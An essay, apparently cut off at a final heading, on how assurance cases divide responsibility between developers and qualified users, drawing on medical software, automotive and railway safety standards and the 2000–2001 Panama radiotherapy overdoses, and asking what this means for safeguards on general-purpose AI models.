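# Developer and user responsibility in AI software: does the assumption of a qualified user hold up against misuse?

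## Assurance cases, conditions of use and misuse

Developers of software that can cause harm usually share responsibility for it with its users. The developer promises that the program will do certain things correctly, provided that the user is a certain kind of person or takes certain steps. Each such requirement is a *condition of use*, and someone with the training or standing it assumes is a *qualified user*. Makers of medical software put conditions of use in manuals and on-screen warnings. AI companies put them in contracts, and some also relax a model's restrictions for professionals whose standing they have checked.

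The division is easiest to see in an *assurance case*, a document in which engineers argue that a system has an important property. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association, sets the rules for drawing such arguments as diagrams. It defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended for one defined purpose in one defined environment. An assurance case for safety is called a *safety case*.

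Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, compare an assurance case to a trial. A jury will doubt a prosecutor's reasoning if there is no evidence, such as fingerprints or witnesses, but it also needs that reasoning to understand what the evidence proves. Software test results likewise need an explanation of why passing those tests means the software is safe.

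### Where the practice came from

The practice began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957, a plutonium reactor at Windscale caught fire. The accident led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, dates the industry's first safety cases to the years after the fire, and the legal duty to write them to 1965. These early cases were narratives in which a plant's designers described what they had built and why.

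Britain had safety rules before Windscale. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (Smith, Sayari Nejad and Wassyng, 2019) explains that the problem was that developers often knew more about the safety of their products than regulators did, and the two had too little contact. A safety case makes developers responsible for explaining why their products are safe. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens turned this into the general principle that whoever creates a risk should control it, while regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, led to the same approach in the North Sea.

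Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change, but this before-and-after figure has no comparison group. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the method's value poor, while granting that few safety activities of any kind have been properly tested. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and recorded a standing complaint that companies can turn the exercise into box-ticking for the regulator.

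In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design in which software controlled the emergency shutdown, and the engineers found they had no good way to fit software into a narrative. They therefore began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goal. Most authors still wrote long prose, and reviewers had to find the argument in it themselves. In response, researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, which shows the argument as a diagram. Regulators now ask for assurance cases well outside nuclear power. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, looks for one from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate.

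Under the old rules, the regulator decided what a developer had to show, but a developer who writes an assurance case also decides what to assume.

### Reading the diagram

In GSN, every statement sits in a box whose shape shows the statement's role. For example, an infusion pump has a battery so that patients can walk to the bathroom, and if the battery runs flat, the medicine stops. The small case below adapts one from Weinstock and Goodenough and adds the assumption in the last row.

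| Box | Shape | What it contains here |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A flat battery does not interrupt the patient's medicine |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Show that staff get a warning in time to plug the pump in |
| Evidence (GSN's word is "solution") | Circle | Results of alarm tests with new and worn batteries, under different electrical loads |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A hospital ward where patients walk about with their pumps |
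| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A trained nurse hears the alarm and plugs the pump in |

A full diagram has smaller goals between the strategy and the evidence. Here there would be at least one such goal, that the alarm starts between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery is empty. Lines with solid arrowheads join a goal to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads join it to its context and assumptions. The lines must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. SCSC cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

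### Argued claims and stated assumptions

The tests in the table show when the alarm sounds but cannot show what happens next. Weinstock and Goodenough ask whether ten minutes is long enough for someone to respond, and whether staff would hear the alarm in every setting. Their example answers both questions with a single sentence in the last box, with no evidence attached.

GSN permits this. SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A goal needs support from smaller goals and finally from evidence, whereas an assumption needs none. Yet the conclusion depends on both to the same degree. Rushby writes each step of an assurance argument in this form:

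p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

Here *c* is the claim and each *p* is something that has to be true for the step to work. He argues that an assumption is logically little different from any other *p*. If no trained nurse is in earshot, every alarm test is still sound, but the conclusion no longer follows. The conclusion may still be true, because a visitor might plug the pump in, but the developer has given no reason to believe it.

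Whoever writes an assurance case has some choice about whether to treat a statement as an assumption or as a goal that needs support, including statements about people. A hospital could turn the assumption about the nurse into a goal, which it would then have to support with training records, rosters and a rule about who may touch the pumps. The pump's manufacturer can only assume the statement is true, because it has never seen the ward.

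The international standards body ISO recognises the difference in its guidance on assurance cases in healthcare, *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025). A manufacturer writing for a regulator may declare assumptions about where and how a hospital will deploy the product, without necessarily arguing for them. A hospital writing for its own management has less room to assume these things, because its case should demonstrate them. Similarly, when several teams write parts of one large case, Rushby asks authors to state an assumption where they define a claim, and someone to check it where another team relies on that claim. An assumption about users is therefore acceptable as long as someone can check it at a later stage.

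Smith and colleagues built an assurance case for 3dfim+, a program that measures brain activity from scans. Their top claim was that the program gives correct outputs when people use it for its intended purpose, in its intended environment and within its operating assumptions. They assumed that people would keep to that purpose and environment. They found no errors in the program's output, but nothing on the screen warned users to supply data that fit its statistical model. A careful user could therefore have unknowingly broken a condition that the assurance case depended on.

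### Three ways a user can defeat the argument

The assumption about the nurse can fail in three quite different ways.

- **An unqualified person acts in good faith.** A relative at the bedside hears the alarm, takes it for a nuisance and switches it off.
- **A qualified person is careless.** A trained nurse silences the alarm, means to come back, and forgets.
- **Someone intends harm.** A person who wants to hurt the patient silences the alarm on purpose. This person may be a stranger or the best-trained nurse on the ward.

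Engineers devised warnings for people like the relative and the forgetful nurse. A label that reads "trained staff only" gives the relative a reason to fetch someone, and a second alarm reminds the nurse. Both want the patient to be well, so information is enough to change what they do. A warning does not stop the person who intends harm, and it may show them which step to sabotage. Training does not help either, because an attacker who is qualified is usually more capable.

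Safety standards for medical devices draw nearly the same line. *Medical devices* (2020), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out how manufacturers should design for human error. It classes both correct use and honest error as "normal use", and manufacturers should assess and reduce the risks of both. Sabotage is "abnormal use", and the IEC's process can be used to identify its risks but not to assess or mitigate them. Carelessness can fall into either category. A nurse's forgetfulness is an error within normal use, but recklessly or deliberately ignoring safety information is abnormal use.

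An act counts as abnormal use only if it is deliberate, it goes against normal use, and the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the design of the user interface. The consultancy Johner Institute says it does not know why the committees included the last condition. That condition makes the limit of the manufacturer's task depend partly on what the manufacturer can prevent. This changes little for a pump, but the provider of an online AI model can inspect each request and decline it, so it is much harder to argue that a malicious request is beyond the provider's control.

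Safety engineers use *reasonably foreseeable misuse* to mean use that the developer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, and much of that is honest error. In discussions of AI, *misuse* generally means using a model to cause harm on purpose, so the term can mislead.

The assurance argument for much specialist software can leave out the malicious user with little loss. *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software* (2024), which concerns a program that reconstructs the shape of the aorta from scans, states that it is "reasonable to assume the user has good intentions". Whether that is reasonable depends on what someone with bad intentions could do with the program.

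### Software with no single intended use

All of these arguments start from an *intended use*. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the standard on risk management for such devices, defines this as the use described in the manufacturer's specifications and instructions. The description typically includes the medical condition, the patients, the kind of user, the surroundings and the device's operating principle. A manufacturer can specify all of these for an infusion pump, and anyone who uses the pump to poison a patient has plainly departed from the intended use.

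A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many kinds of task. Its developer has no comparable list to fill in, because the user may be a nurse, a schoolchild or a burglar, and may be anywhere with an internet connection. Purposes are also hard to separate. Someone who plans to repair a piece of software and someone who plans to break into it can both ask the model to find its weak point, and a model that is good at helping with one job will tend to be good at helping with the other.

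This makes it hard for the developer to choose a top goal. If the goal covers only a few named purposes, the argument may be sound, but it does not apply to most of what people do with the model. The developer could instead claim that the model is safe in every use, but ISO states in its healthcare guidance that it is not credible to claim a property holds in all scenarios for any system. In practice, AI companies tend to list the uses they forbid.

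That list is the core of a *usage policy*, the contract terms in which an AI provider sets out what users must and must not do. The policy is a condition of use in legal form and binds anyone who accepts it. It gives the provider grounds to act against a user who breaks it, but does not physically prevent the breach.

An *access tier* is a level of service whose restrictions depend on what the provider has verified about the user. A security researcher might submit a *credential*, which is evidence that someone else can check, such as a licence or a registry entry. The researcher could then get answers that are unavailable to the general public. For people who apply, the provider has evidence for part of what it would otherwise have to assume about them.

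*Safeguards* are measures a provider takes to hinder misuse. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for signs of harm), monitor accounts and ban offenders. These measures do not require the user's good will, so they are part of the developer's responsibility.

A developer claiming that a general-purpose model is acceptably safe can appeal to all three. But some users mean to do harm, so how much of that claim can rest on what users have promised or proved about themselves, and how much must rest on the safeguards alone?

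## How an assurance case assigns responsibility to the user

The assurance case for AortaGeomRecon, the aorta program from the previous section, states which duties fall on the user. The program builds a three-dimensional model of the aorta, the body's largest artery, from a chest CT scan, which is a stack of X-ray slices. The aorta rises from the heart, bends over and runs down towards the abdomen, so a horizontal slice through the chest can cut it twice. The user crops the scan to the right region and marks the centre of both cuts on one slice. The program then traces the artery's outline from those marks through the other slices, so misplaced marks give it the wrong starting point.

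Spencer Smith and Jingyi Lin, of McMaster University in Canada, present the case in *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software*.

### The top goal and its four parts

Their top goal matches the one for 3dfim+, the brain-scan program: correct outputs, as long as people use the program as intended and within its operating assumptions. They divide it into four smaller goals:

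- **Good requirements.** The document that sets out what the program should do is complete, correct and unambiguous.
- **Correct implementation.** The program does what that document requires.
- **Assumptions defined.** The developers have written down every relevant assumption about how the program will operate.
- **Inputs valid.** The data that users supply satisfy those assumptions.

Smith and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this division in their 3dfim+ case. If the requirements are right and the program meets them, a wrong output can only come from a failed assumption. The developers therefore have to show that they found all the assumptions and that these hold. Smith and colleagues borrowed the scheme from an assurance case for medical devices.

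The evidence for correct implementation includes a number. Whenever someone changes AortaGeomRecon's code, an automatic test compares its results with a trusted solution. For real scans, that solution comes from an older program that another developer wrote using a different method. The test uses the Dice coefficient, a standard measure of overlap:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels that both solutions label as aorta, FP is the number that only AortaGeomRecon labels, and FN is the number that only the other solution labels. If each solution labels 1,000 pixels and they agree on 950, the coefficient is 1,900 / 2,000, or 95%, the lowest score that Smith and Lin accept.

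An assurance case for a medical program normally includes a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways the product could hurt someone. Smith and Lin deliberately left it out, so their case can establish that the model of the aorta is accurate, but it does not cover what happens to a patient when someone uses the model badly.

### Four pieces of evidence for valid inputs

Developers can inspect their own requirements, code and list of assumptions, but users supply the inputs. According to Smith and Lin, the goal of valid inputs requires that users know which inputs are valid and use only those. Smith and Lin support this goal with four pieces of evidence.

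| Evidence | What it establishes | What still depends on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the program receives bad data and reports an error | The program rejects the bad data that the developers tested | Not supplying bad data that the program cannot recognise |
| A written list of input assumptions, such as that the image contains an aorta | Users can look the assumptions up | Reading and understanding them |
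| A written list of user responsibilities, such as making sure that the input meets the requirements | Users can find out what the developers expect | Doing it |
| A warning that only qualified people should use the program, with a link to the instructions | The program displays the warning | Being qualified, and following the instructions |

The warning appears when the user opens the program. It reads, "Only qualified persons who have reviewed the user instructions should use the software." It also states that AortaGeomRecon is not responsible for detecting whether the CT scan is correct. The user must press Confirm to continue. After that, Smith and Lin write, the user is responsible for supplying valid inputs.

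Developers have to leave some responsibility to the user. AortaGeomRecon's code documentation describes a function that checks whether the two starting points still have their default coordinates. This detects when a user forgot to place the points, but it accepts a point placed in the wrong blood vessel.

### The assumption of good intentions

At the top of their diagram, Smith and Lin assume that people will use the program as intended. Besides users' good intentions, they give a practical reason for this assumption. Without it, the software would have to detect its surroundings and check how people were using it, which would be very challenging.

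The developers did not check the assumption because checking it is difficult, but that difficulty is not evidence that the assumption is true. Users' good intentions are evidence for only part of it, since a well-meaning student might still try the program on an artery in the leg, which is outside its intended purpose.

The warning fills some of that gap, but only for people who mean well, so it depends on the same assumption.

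### What the 3dfim+ case uncovered

AortaGeomRecon's assurance case builds on earlier ones. *Building an Assurance Case for Aorta Geometry Reconstruction Software* (Lin, 2023) describes starting with the kinds of evidence researchers had used for other scientific software, then adding requirements where new evidence made them necessary. The 3dfim+ case shows why a warning became part of that evidence.

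3dfim+ calculates how closely the measured activity at each point in the brain follows a signal that a researcher expects to see, such as activity that switches on and off with a task. One of its calculations assumes that the two signals are linearly related and jointly normally distributed. The program, about 1,700 lines of code, already existed, and Smith and colleagues examined it from the outside without changing it.

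To support the goal of valid inputs, Smith and colleagues needed evidence that the program stops when data break its assumptions and that users know which data are suitable. They found neither. The program did not check its input or show an on-screen warning, and its documentation did not state the assumptions. They say they would probably not have asked how users know what is valid if the method had not required them to argue the point.

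The best defence of writing conditions of use into an assurance case is that it makes the user's duties explicit. Users of 3dfim+ always had a duty to choose suitable data, because unsuitable data could produce misleading correlations, but nobody had told them so. The 3dfim+ paper says that the user's responsibility "can easily be forgotten". Once developers write a duty down, a reviewer can object to it and a hospital can train its staff to carry it out. The developers may also find that the software could take over part of it. *A Case Study in Assurance Case Development for Scientific Software* (Sayari Nejad, 2017), the thesis on which the 3dfim+ paper builds, concluded that more input checks would increase confidence in the program.

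Software cannot take over every duty, however. Smith and colleagues point out that it can check that measurements of brain activity are positive but can never determine whether 3dfim+ is the right tool for a particular experiment. They therefore added a warning to their assurance case, although the program itself still lacked one. Smith and Lin likewise conclude that sometimes the only way to deal with a problem is to make it explicitly the user's responsibility.

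Smith and colleagues compare the user to a driver, who is responsible for operating a car safely. The comparison fits the division of labour, since a carmaker cannot drive for its customers. But the authorities can take away a driver's licence, and drivers have to pass a test, while nobody tests the users of 3dfim+.

### A claim that careless users cannot refute

AortaGeomRecon's top goal is a conditional claim. If Q stands for "the user meets the conditions of use", it has the form:

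IF Q THEN the output is correct

Only a wrong output from a user who met the conditions can refute this claim. It would not be refuted even if nine users in ten loaded unsuitable scans and got useless models. The claim is still useful to a laboratory that can make sure its staff meet the conditions. But it does not show how often users in general get correct outputs, which matters to a patient who does not know who ran the program.

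Developers can also make a conditional claim easier to defend by adding conditions. In the abstract of Sayari Nejad's thesis, the top goal for 3dfim+ has two conditions, the intended purpose and the intended environment. The version she published with Smith and Wassyng two years later adds a third, the operating assumptions. This makes the claim more accurate, but it also means that more wrong outputs do not count against it.

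Programmers have long used conditional promises to divide work between parts of a program. In *Applying “Design by Contract”*, Meyer (1992) compares a routine (a small unit of code that performs one task) to a Paris courier who promises delivery within four hours if the customer pays 100 francs and the parcel weighs no more than 5 kilograms. A routine likewise has a *precondition*, which the code that calls it must satisfy. If the precondition fails, the routine "is not bound to do anything", and Meyer treats the failure as a bug in the calling code.

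That rule works well when the caller is also software. A programmer can find the faulty call and correct it, and the correction stays in place. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, can also test preconditions while a program runs.

People who teach the method do not extend it to human users. Gotshalks (2009) tells students in university lecture slides that contracts govern communication between pieces of software, not between software and humans. In its Eiffel tutorial, Eiffel Software likewise advises programmers to catch mistaken user input with ordinary checks rather than contracts. Meyer himself describes a complete contract as one between "honest parties".

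AortaGeomRecon's developers write ordinary checks where they can. For everything else, their assurance holds only if the user meets certain conditions, and they cannot test or correct the user in advance.

### What the warning establishes

A developer can confirm in a few seconds that the warning appears. But the inputs are valid only if the user reads the warning, recognises whether it applies to them, and either leaves or follows the instructions. A click on Confirm doesn't show that the user did any of this.

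Developers could give the program to newcomers and count how many open the instructions and how many then load a suitable scan. Smith and Lin include usability and ease of learning among the qualities to test, but they report no measurement of whether people heed the warning.

Even a conscientious user would struggle to obey the warning, because it does not define "qualified". It links to two pages. The first, *User Instructions* (Lin, 2023), explains how to install the program, load a scan and place the two points, and includes tips on adjusting the settings, which Lin drew from six sample scans. The second, AortaGeomRecon's design document, explains the algorithm. Neither page gives readers a way to judge whether they are qualified.

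The developers treat their expert reviewers differently. Smith and Lin want the expert who approves their documents to have taken a course in medical imaging or to have equivalent experience, and they count the expert's credentials as evidence. Smith and colleagues are even stricter, writing that "we should say what qualified means before we start looking for a reviewer". They check each reviewer's background against criteria set beforehand and require a written justification for any exception. One of their reviewers had an engineering degree and more than ten years in medical imaging.

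The difference probably exists because a developer picks a few reviewers and can ask each for a résumé, whereas anyone can download AortaGeomRecon from the code-sharing site GitHub. Yet a user's mistake directly affects the model of a patient's aorta, while a reviewer's may affect only a document.

Makers of comparable commercial products describe their users more precisely. TeraRecon, whose program Aorta.CT also outlines the aorta, states in its clearance documents (FDA, 2025) that only people trained in the software's function, capabilities and limitations should use it. The clearance for another program, AiORTA - Plan (reproduced by Innolitics, 2026), limits it to prescription use, and its maker holds a licensed healthcare practitioner "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of the outlines. A hospital can check whether someone has a licence, but it cannot check whether they are "qualified"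 until somebody defines the word.

Also, not everyone who runs AortaGeomRecon sees its warning. According to its code documentation, the warning is part of the user interface, while the calculations are in a separate component that other programs should be able to use without that interface. A programmer who calls the calculations from a script never sees the warning or the Confirm button.

### How the users change the overall risk

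A sound argument is only one ingredient of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess an assurance case from four perspectives and treat its logical soundness separately from its probability. For a conditional claim the difference can be large, because the overall risk depends on how many people meet the condition:

P(harm) = P(Q) × P(harm | Q) + P(not Q) × P(harm | not Q)

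P(Q) is the share of uses in which the user meets the conditions, and P(harm | Q) is the rate of harm in those uses. The other two terms cover the uses in which the user does not meet the conditions.

No one has published harm rates for AortaGeomRecon, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that the only condition is to be qualified, and that a medical program leads to harm in 0.1% of uses by qualified people and 5% of uses by unqualified people. If 1% of uses are by unqualified people, the overall rate is:

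0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%

The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Uses by unqualified people | Overall rate of harm | Share of all harm that comes from those uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.149% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 85% |
| 50% | 2.55% | 98% |

The claim that harm is rare when qualified people use the program is equally true in every row, but the overall rate of harm in the last row is more than 25 times that in the first.

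These figures also affect where a developer should focus. With 10% of uses by unqualified people, a program that never led a qualified user into harm would still have an overall rate of 0.5%, barely lower than 0.59%. A warning that halved the unqualified share to 5% would lower the rate to about 0.35%. In this example, an effective warning lowers the rate more than perfect code would, so it matters a good deal whether the warning works.

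Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, use the same arithmetic for an assessor who has doubts about an assurance case. Suppose that the assessor believes a system's chance of failure is below *y*, but thinks there is a probability *x* that this is wrong, perhaps because an assumption is false. In the worst case, a system that breaks the claim always fails. The assessor's overall probability of failure is then at most:

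(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

Under the formula, to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an assessor with a good argument for once in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% confident in that argument. The paper expresses doubt that real experts would claim much higher confidence than this, or that anyone would believe them if they did. It is hard to be that confident in an untested assumption about users.

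Their worst case is too pessimistic for honest beginners, most of whom would do no harm, but it is more accurate for people who are trying to do harm.

### Why misuse is worse than the formula suggests

In the example, the unqualified share of users is fixed, as though users arrived at random. This is roughly right for honest mistakes, since a student doesn't choose a program because they might misread a scan with it. But people who want to do harm choose tools that help them do it, so their share of users rises with the tool's usefulness for harm. It may rise further when other developers restrict their products.

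Attackers also succeed more often than careless people have accidents. Suppose each use by an unqualified person and each attempt by an attacker has a 5% chance of causing harm. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and a higher chance if they learn from each failure, whereas an honest user who noticed something going wrong would stop.

A small group of malicious users can therefore raise the overall rate of harm considerably. Suppose that, in the case where 1% of uses are by unqualified people, malicious users account for another 0.1% of uses and cause harm in half of them. These malicious users add 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, as much as all the honest unqualified people together. If word spreads and malicious users' share of uses rises to 1%, they add 0.5 points, and the overall rate goes from about 0.2% to 0.65%. The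 formula also counts every harmful event equally, although an attacker may aim for the largest harm possible.

Some attackers are qualified, so the sum's term for qualified users can also be wrong. If Q means only that the user has the right training, a malicious radiologist satisfies it, and the 0.1% rate for qualified users, which a developer might have measured with honest volunteers, would be too low. If Q also requires good intentions, the radiologist does not satisfy it, but no one could tell that from a training record.

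Probability can still be useful for assessing attacks. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that some people reject probabilistic measures of security because attackers act on purpose, and they liken this to an earlier reluctance to apply probability to software failures. But probabilities for attackers are much harder to obtain, because watching ordinary users reveals little about attackers. Safety cases that include an attacker have to estimate these probabilities in other ways.

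AortaGeomRecon is of almost no use to someone who wants to falsify a patient's results, because they would still need access to the records and could alter an image with ordinary editing software. The share of malicious users is therefore probably close to zero, and assuming good intentions creates little risk. A general-purpose model is much more useful to an attacker, so if its developer also assumed good intentions, the calculation could omit the largest source of harm.

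## When conditions of use work in safety engineering

Conditions of use are well regarded in industries where one company builds a part and another builds a machine around it. These conditions are worded much like AortaGeomRecon's warning, but they are addressed to a particular company, which has work to do before anyone may use the product.

### One condition in a car

Suppliers often design a chip before any carmaker has ordered it. This made ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, awkward to apply, because the standard starts from the hazards of a particular vehicle. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* explains that component makers often did not know how their parts would be used in a car or which other parts would surround them.

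The standard therefore allows a *safety element out of context*, a part that a supplier develops for an assumed vehicle. The standard's guidelines cover this in a separate clause (ISO, 2012). The supplier works out what a car would probably need from the part, designs the part to match, and records its assumptions about the rest of the car, called *assumptions of use*. Examples in Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) include timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. The customer receives a *safety manual* that explains how to integrate, configure and test the part.

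Suppose that a chip controls the motor in a car's power steering. The figures here are invented, but the steps follow the standard.

1. **The chip maker finds a failure it cannot handle alone.** If the chip freezes, the motor may keep pulling the wheel to one side, and a frozen chip cannot report its own failure.
2. **The chip maker writes an assumption of use.** A separate circuit, called a watchdog, must cut power to the motor within 50 milliseconds of the chip going silent.
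3. **The steering supplier takes the condition on.** Its engineers copy the condition into their own requirements and add a watchdog to the design.
4. **The engineers produce evidence.** On a test bench they freeze the chip again and again, at different moments, and time how long the motor takes to lose power.
5. **An assessor checks the file.** For functions with the strictest safety rating, which steering can have, the assessor must be independent of the department that designed the system.

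If the bench test gives 60 milliseconds, the supplier has to analyse the mismatch rather than sign the condition off. If this particular car stays controllable for 80 milliseconds after the chip freezes, the supplier can argue that 60 is acceptable. Otherwise it has to change its own design or persuade the chip maker to change the chip.

Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a safety manual for automotive chips, states that all assumptions of use "shall be verified and fulfilled by the System Integrator", the company that builds the chip into something larger. For example, a steering supplier that fits a required watchdog but never tests it has fulfilled the assumption without verifying it.

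### Railways and factories

European railways have a similar scheme for electronic signalling under the standard EN 50129, which calls the conditions *safety-related application conditions*. Railway safety cases come in layers. The maker of a signalling controller writes one for the product, a signalling company may write another for a type of installation, and a third covers a particular stretch of line. At each layer, the writers must show that they have either fulfilled each condition they inherited or passed it on to the next layer.

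A signalling company fulfils the condition by fitting the watchdog in a controller that must turn signals red if its chip freezes. But a watchdog can break without anyone noticing, so it has to be tested every year. The signalling company won't be there to do this, so it makes the yearly test a condition for the railway. The railway can't pass the condition on to anyone else, so it has to include the test in its maintenance plan. An independent safety assessor reports on the whole case before the authority approves the system.

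The requirement to fulfil a condition or carry it forward guards against the problem in 3dfim+, where users had a duty nobody had told them about.

The third scheme comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which ISO 26262 adapts for cars. A supplier who claims that a component complies must provide a safety manual listing its functions, the ways it can fail and the limits on its use. For software, the manual should also state the minimum knowledge expected of whoever integrates it. AortaGeomRecon's phrase "qualified persons" lacks such a definition. The assessor's independence increases with the safety level, from a different person at the lowest levels to a separate organisation at the highest.

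Unlike a warning, each scheme involves a recipient the supplier can name, requires that recipient to produce evidence, and has someone else check it. A supplier can still tick off a long list of assumptions without thinking carefully, a complaint that Sujan and colleagues recorded about safety cases in general. But even a false tick is a signed statement that an assessor can test.

### Design first, information last

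Engineers are supposed to rely on conditions of use only after they have exhausted better measures. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, ranks the options, and ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, ranks them in nearly the same order. The infusion pump that Weinstock and Goodenough describe has features that fit the first two levels of this ranking.

| Order | Kind of measure | Infusion pump |
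|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe design, which removes the hazard | A barcode reader takes the drug's details from the bag, so nobody has to type them |
| 2 | Protective measures, which limit a hazard that remains | The pump compares the dose with a library of safe ranges and triggers a warning if it is outside them |
| 3 | Information for the user, including training | A manual tells nurses to check the dose |

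Under ISO 12100, a designer may not use information for users as a substitute for inherently safe design or protective measures such as safeguards. The European edition of ISO 14971 published in 2012 was stricter and did not allow manufacturers to count such information as reducing the risk at all.

The order reflects how much each measure requires of people, and information requires the most. Some pumps let patients press a button for extra morphine. Weinstock and Goodenough note that such a pump must prevent an overdose however often the patient presses the button. That limit holds whether the patient is confused or wants more morphine. Measures at the top of the order can therefore restrain someone who intends to break the rules, although engineers adopted them mostly to prevent accidents.

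Both standards also require designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The examples in ISO 12100 include losing concentration, taking the "line of least resistance" and giving in to pressure to keep a machine running. Designers must ask whether workers would have a reason to bypass a protective measure, for instance because it slows them down. Under ISO 14971, foreseeable misuse can include intentional misuse and misuse by professionals. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss a shortcut just because a trained person took it on purpose.

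### The Panama radiotherapy accident

In 2000 and 2001, trained staff at a cancer hospital in Panama took a shortcut of this kind with a program that calculated radiation doses. The fullest account is *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), which a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote after visiting the hospital.

The Instituto Oncológico Nacional treated pelvic tumours with gamma rays from a cobalt machine, using blocks to shield healthy tissue. A physicist traced the outline of each block on a tablet. A planning program from Multidata, a small company in St. Louis, then calculated how long the machine should stay on to deliver the dose the doctor had prescribed. In the mode that also produced a map of the dose, the program accepted at most four blocks for each beam direction.

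One oncologist wanted five blocks. Borrás (2006), in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, explains that the fifth protected the scar of patients who had had a hysterectomy. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which meant that patients received a few per cent less than the prescribed dose. They understood the error and accepted it for the time being. In August 2000 they found what looked like a better method. They traced all the blocks together, first the inner edges in one loop and then the outer edges in another, so that the program treated them as a single block. This was also quicker, and they began using it even when there were only four blocks.

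The calculated time was essentially correct if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice what it should have been if they ran in the same direction. The hospital had no written procedure, so staff did it both ways.

The IAEA's team later reproduced the error. With two loops in the same direction, the program underestimated the dose at a depth of 10 centimetres by half, so it doubled the treatment time. The number and size of the blocks hardly mattered, since one small block in a corner was enough to cause the error. The program gave no warning and drew the same diagram as for a correct entry, with the blocks in their correct positions.

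#### What the manual asked for

Multidata's manual made the user responsible for validating any result, with the instruction to "VERIFY THE RESULTS OBTAINED THROUGH INDEPENDENT MEANS". It also stated the limit of four blocks.

Accounts differ on how clearly the manual explained the rest. Borrás writes that the instructions were to trace one block at a time. The IAEA's team, which quotes the manual, found no instructions on how to trace the outlines and concluded that readers had to infer the method from remarks in different chapters. One remark was that the calculation gave the same result whether an outline was traced clockwise or anticlockwise. A physicist could easily have taken this to mean that direction did not matter.

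The hospital checked its work, but no check covered the treatment times that the program calculated under the new method. Two physicists signed each patient's chart to confirm that someone had copied the program's figures correctly, but neither recalculated the treatment time. The staff also checked the cobalt machine regularly. Outside auditors tested the planning program in February 1999 and again in February 2001, six months after the new method came into use, and both times its doses were accurate to within about 2%. Nobody had told the 2001 auditors about the new method, so they entered the blocks the old way.

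#### How staff found the error

In November 2000, doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea. They asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists checked the charts and found nothing wrong, presumably because the charts agreed with the program. More patients fell ill in December. The physicists traced the problem in March 2001 and confirmed it by measuring the dose in a tank of water.

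The affected patients' treatment times were about double those of similar patients, but the team thought the working conditions had made this hard to spot. The hospital was treating 70 to 80 people a day on one machine, from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and in the evening often only a technologist was present. The doctors who followed up the patients worked at a different site.

Twenty-eight patients received overdoses. Eight of them had died by the time the IAEA's team visited in May 2001, at least five probably from radiation. Borrás reports that 23 had died by September 2005, at least 18 of them from radiation. The first patient to die had received 94 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the 40 the doctor had prescribed.

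#### What followed

Panama prosecuted three physicists. In November 2004 a court sentenced two to four years in prison and acquitted the third. The two were also banned from practising, for seven years according to Borrás, or for at least four according to a Panamanian newspaper cited by Baseline, a technology magazine. Both physicists appealed. The same newspaper reported that the three defendants were among only four people in Panama qualified for the work.

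Baseline's *We Did Nothing Wrong* reports that Olivia Saldaña, one of the convicted physicists, thought she was "home free" when she adopted the method, having consulted both a doctor and the software's manual.

In a June press release, Multidata (2001) noted that the manual specified the four-block limit and recommended checking results by measurement, and the company warned customers not to try to "fool" the system. After the convictions, its business manager called the physicists negligent.

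The FDA, the US medical regulator, spread the blame more widely, listing three contributing factors: the hospital's failure to verify treatment plans, the way staff entered the blocks, and the way the software interpreted them. In 2003 a court ordered Multidata to stop making and distributing radiotherapy devices until it had corrected its problems. Dickinson (2003), in *FDA Targets Device GMPs in Consent Decree*, reports that FDA inspectors had found manufacturing deficiencies at every visit since 1993, and that the firm had not identified the root cause of its software problems. Multidata began recalling the program in September 2001 and took until early 2003 to finish.

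Patients and their families sued the company in the United States. The Fifth Circuit's *Johnston v. Multidata Systems International Corp* (2008) recounts how Missouri courts sent them to Panama, where the courts turned them away. The appeals court then ruled that Texas courts had no jurisdiction either. None of these rulings settled whether the software was defective.

### What makes a condition dependable

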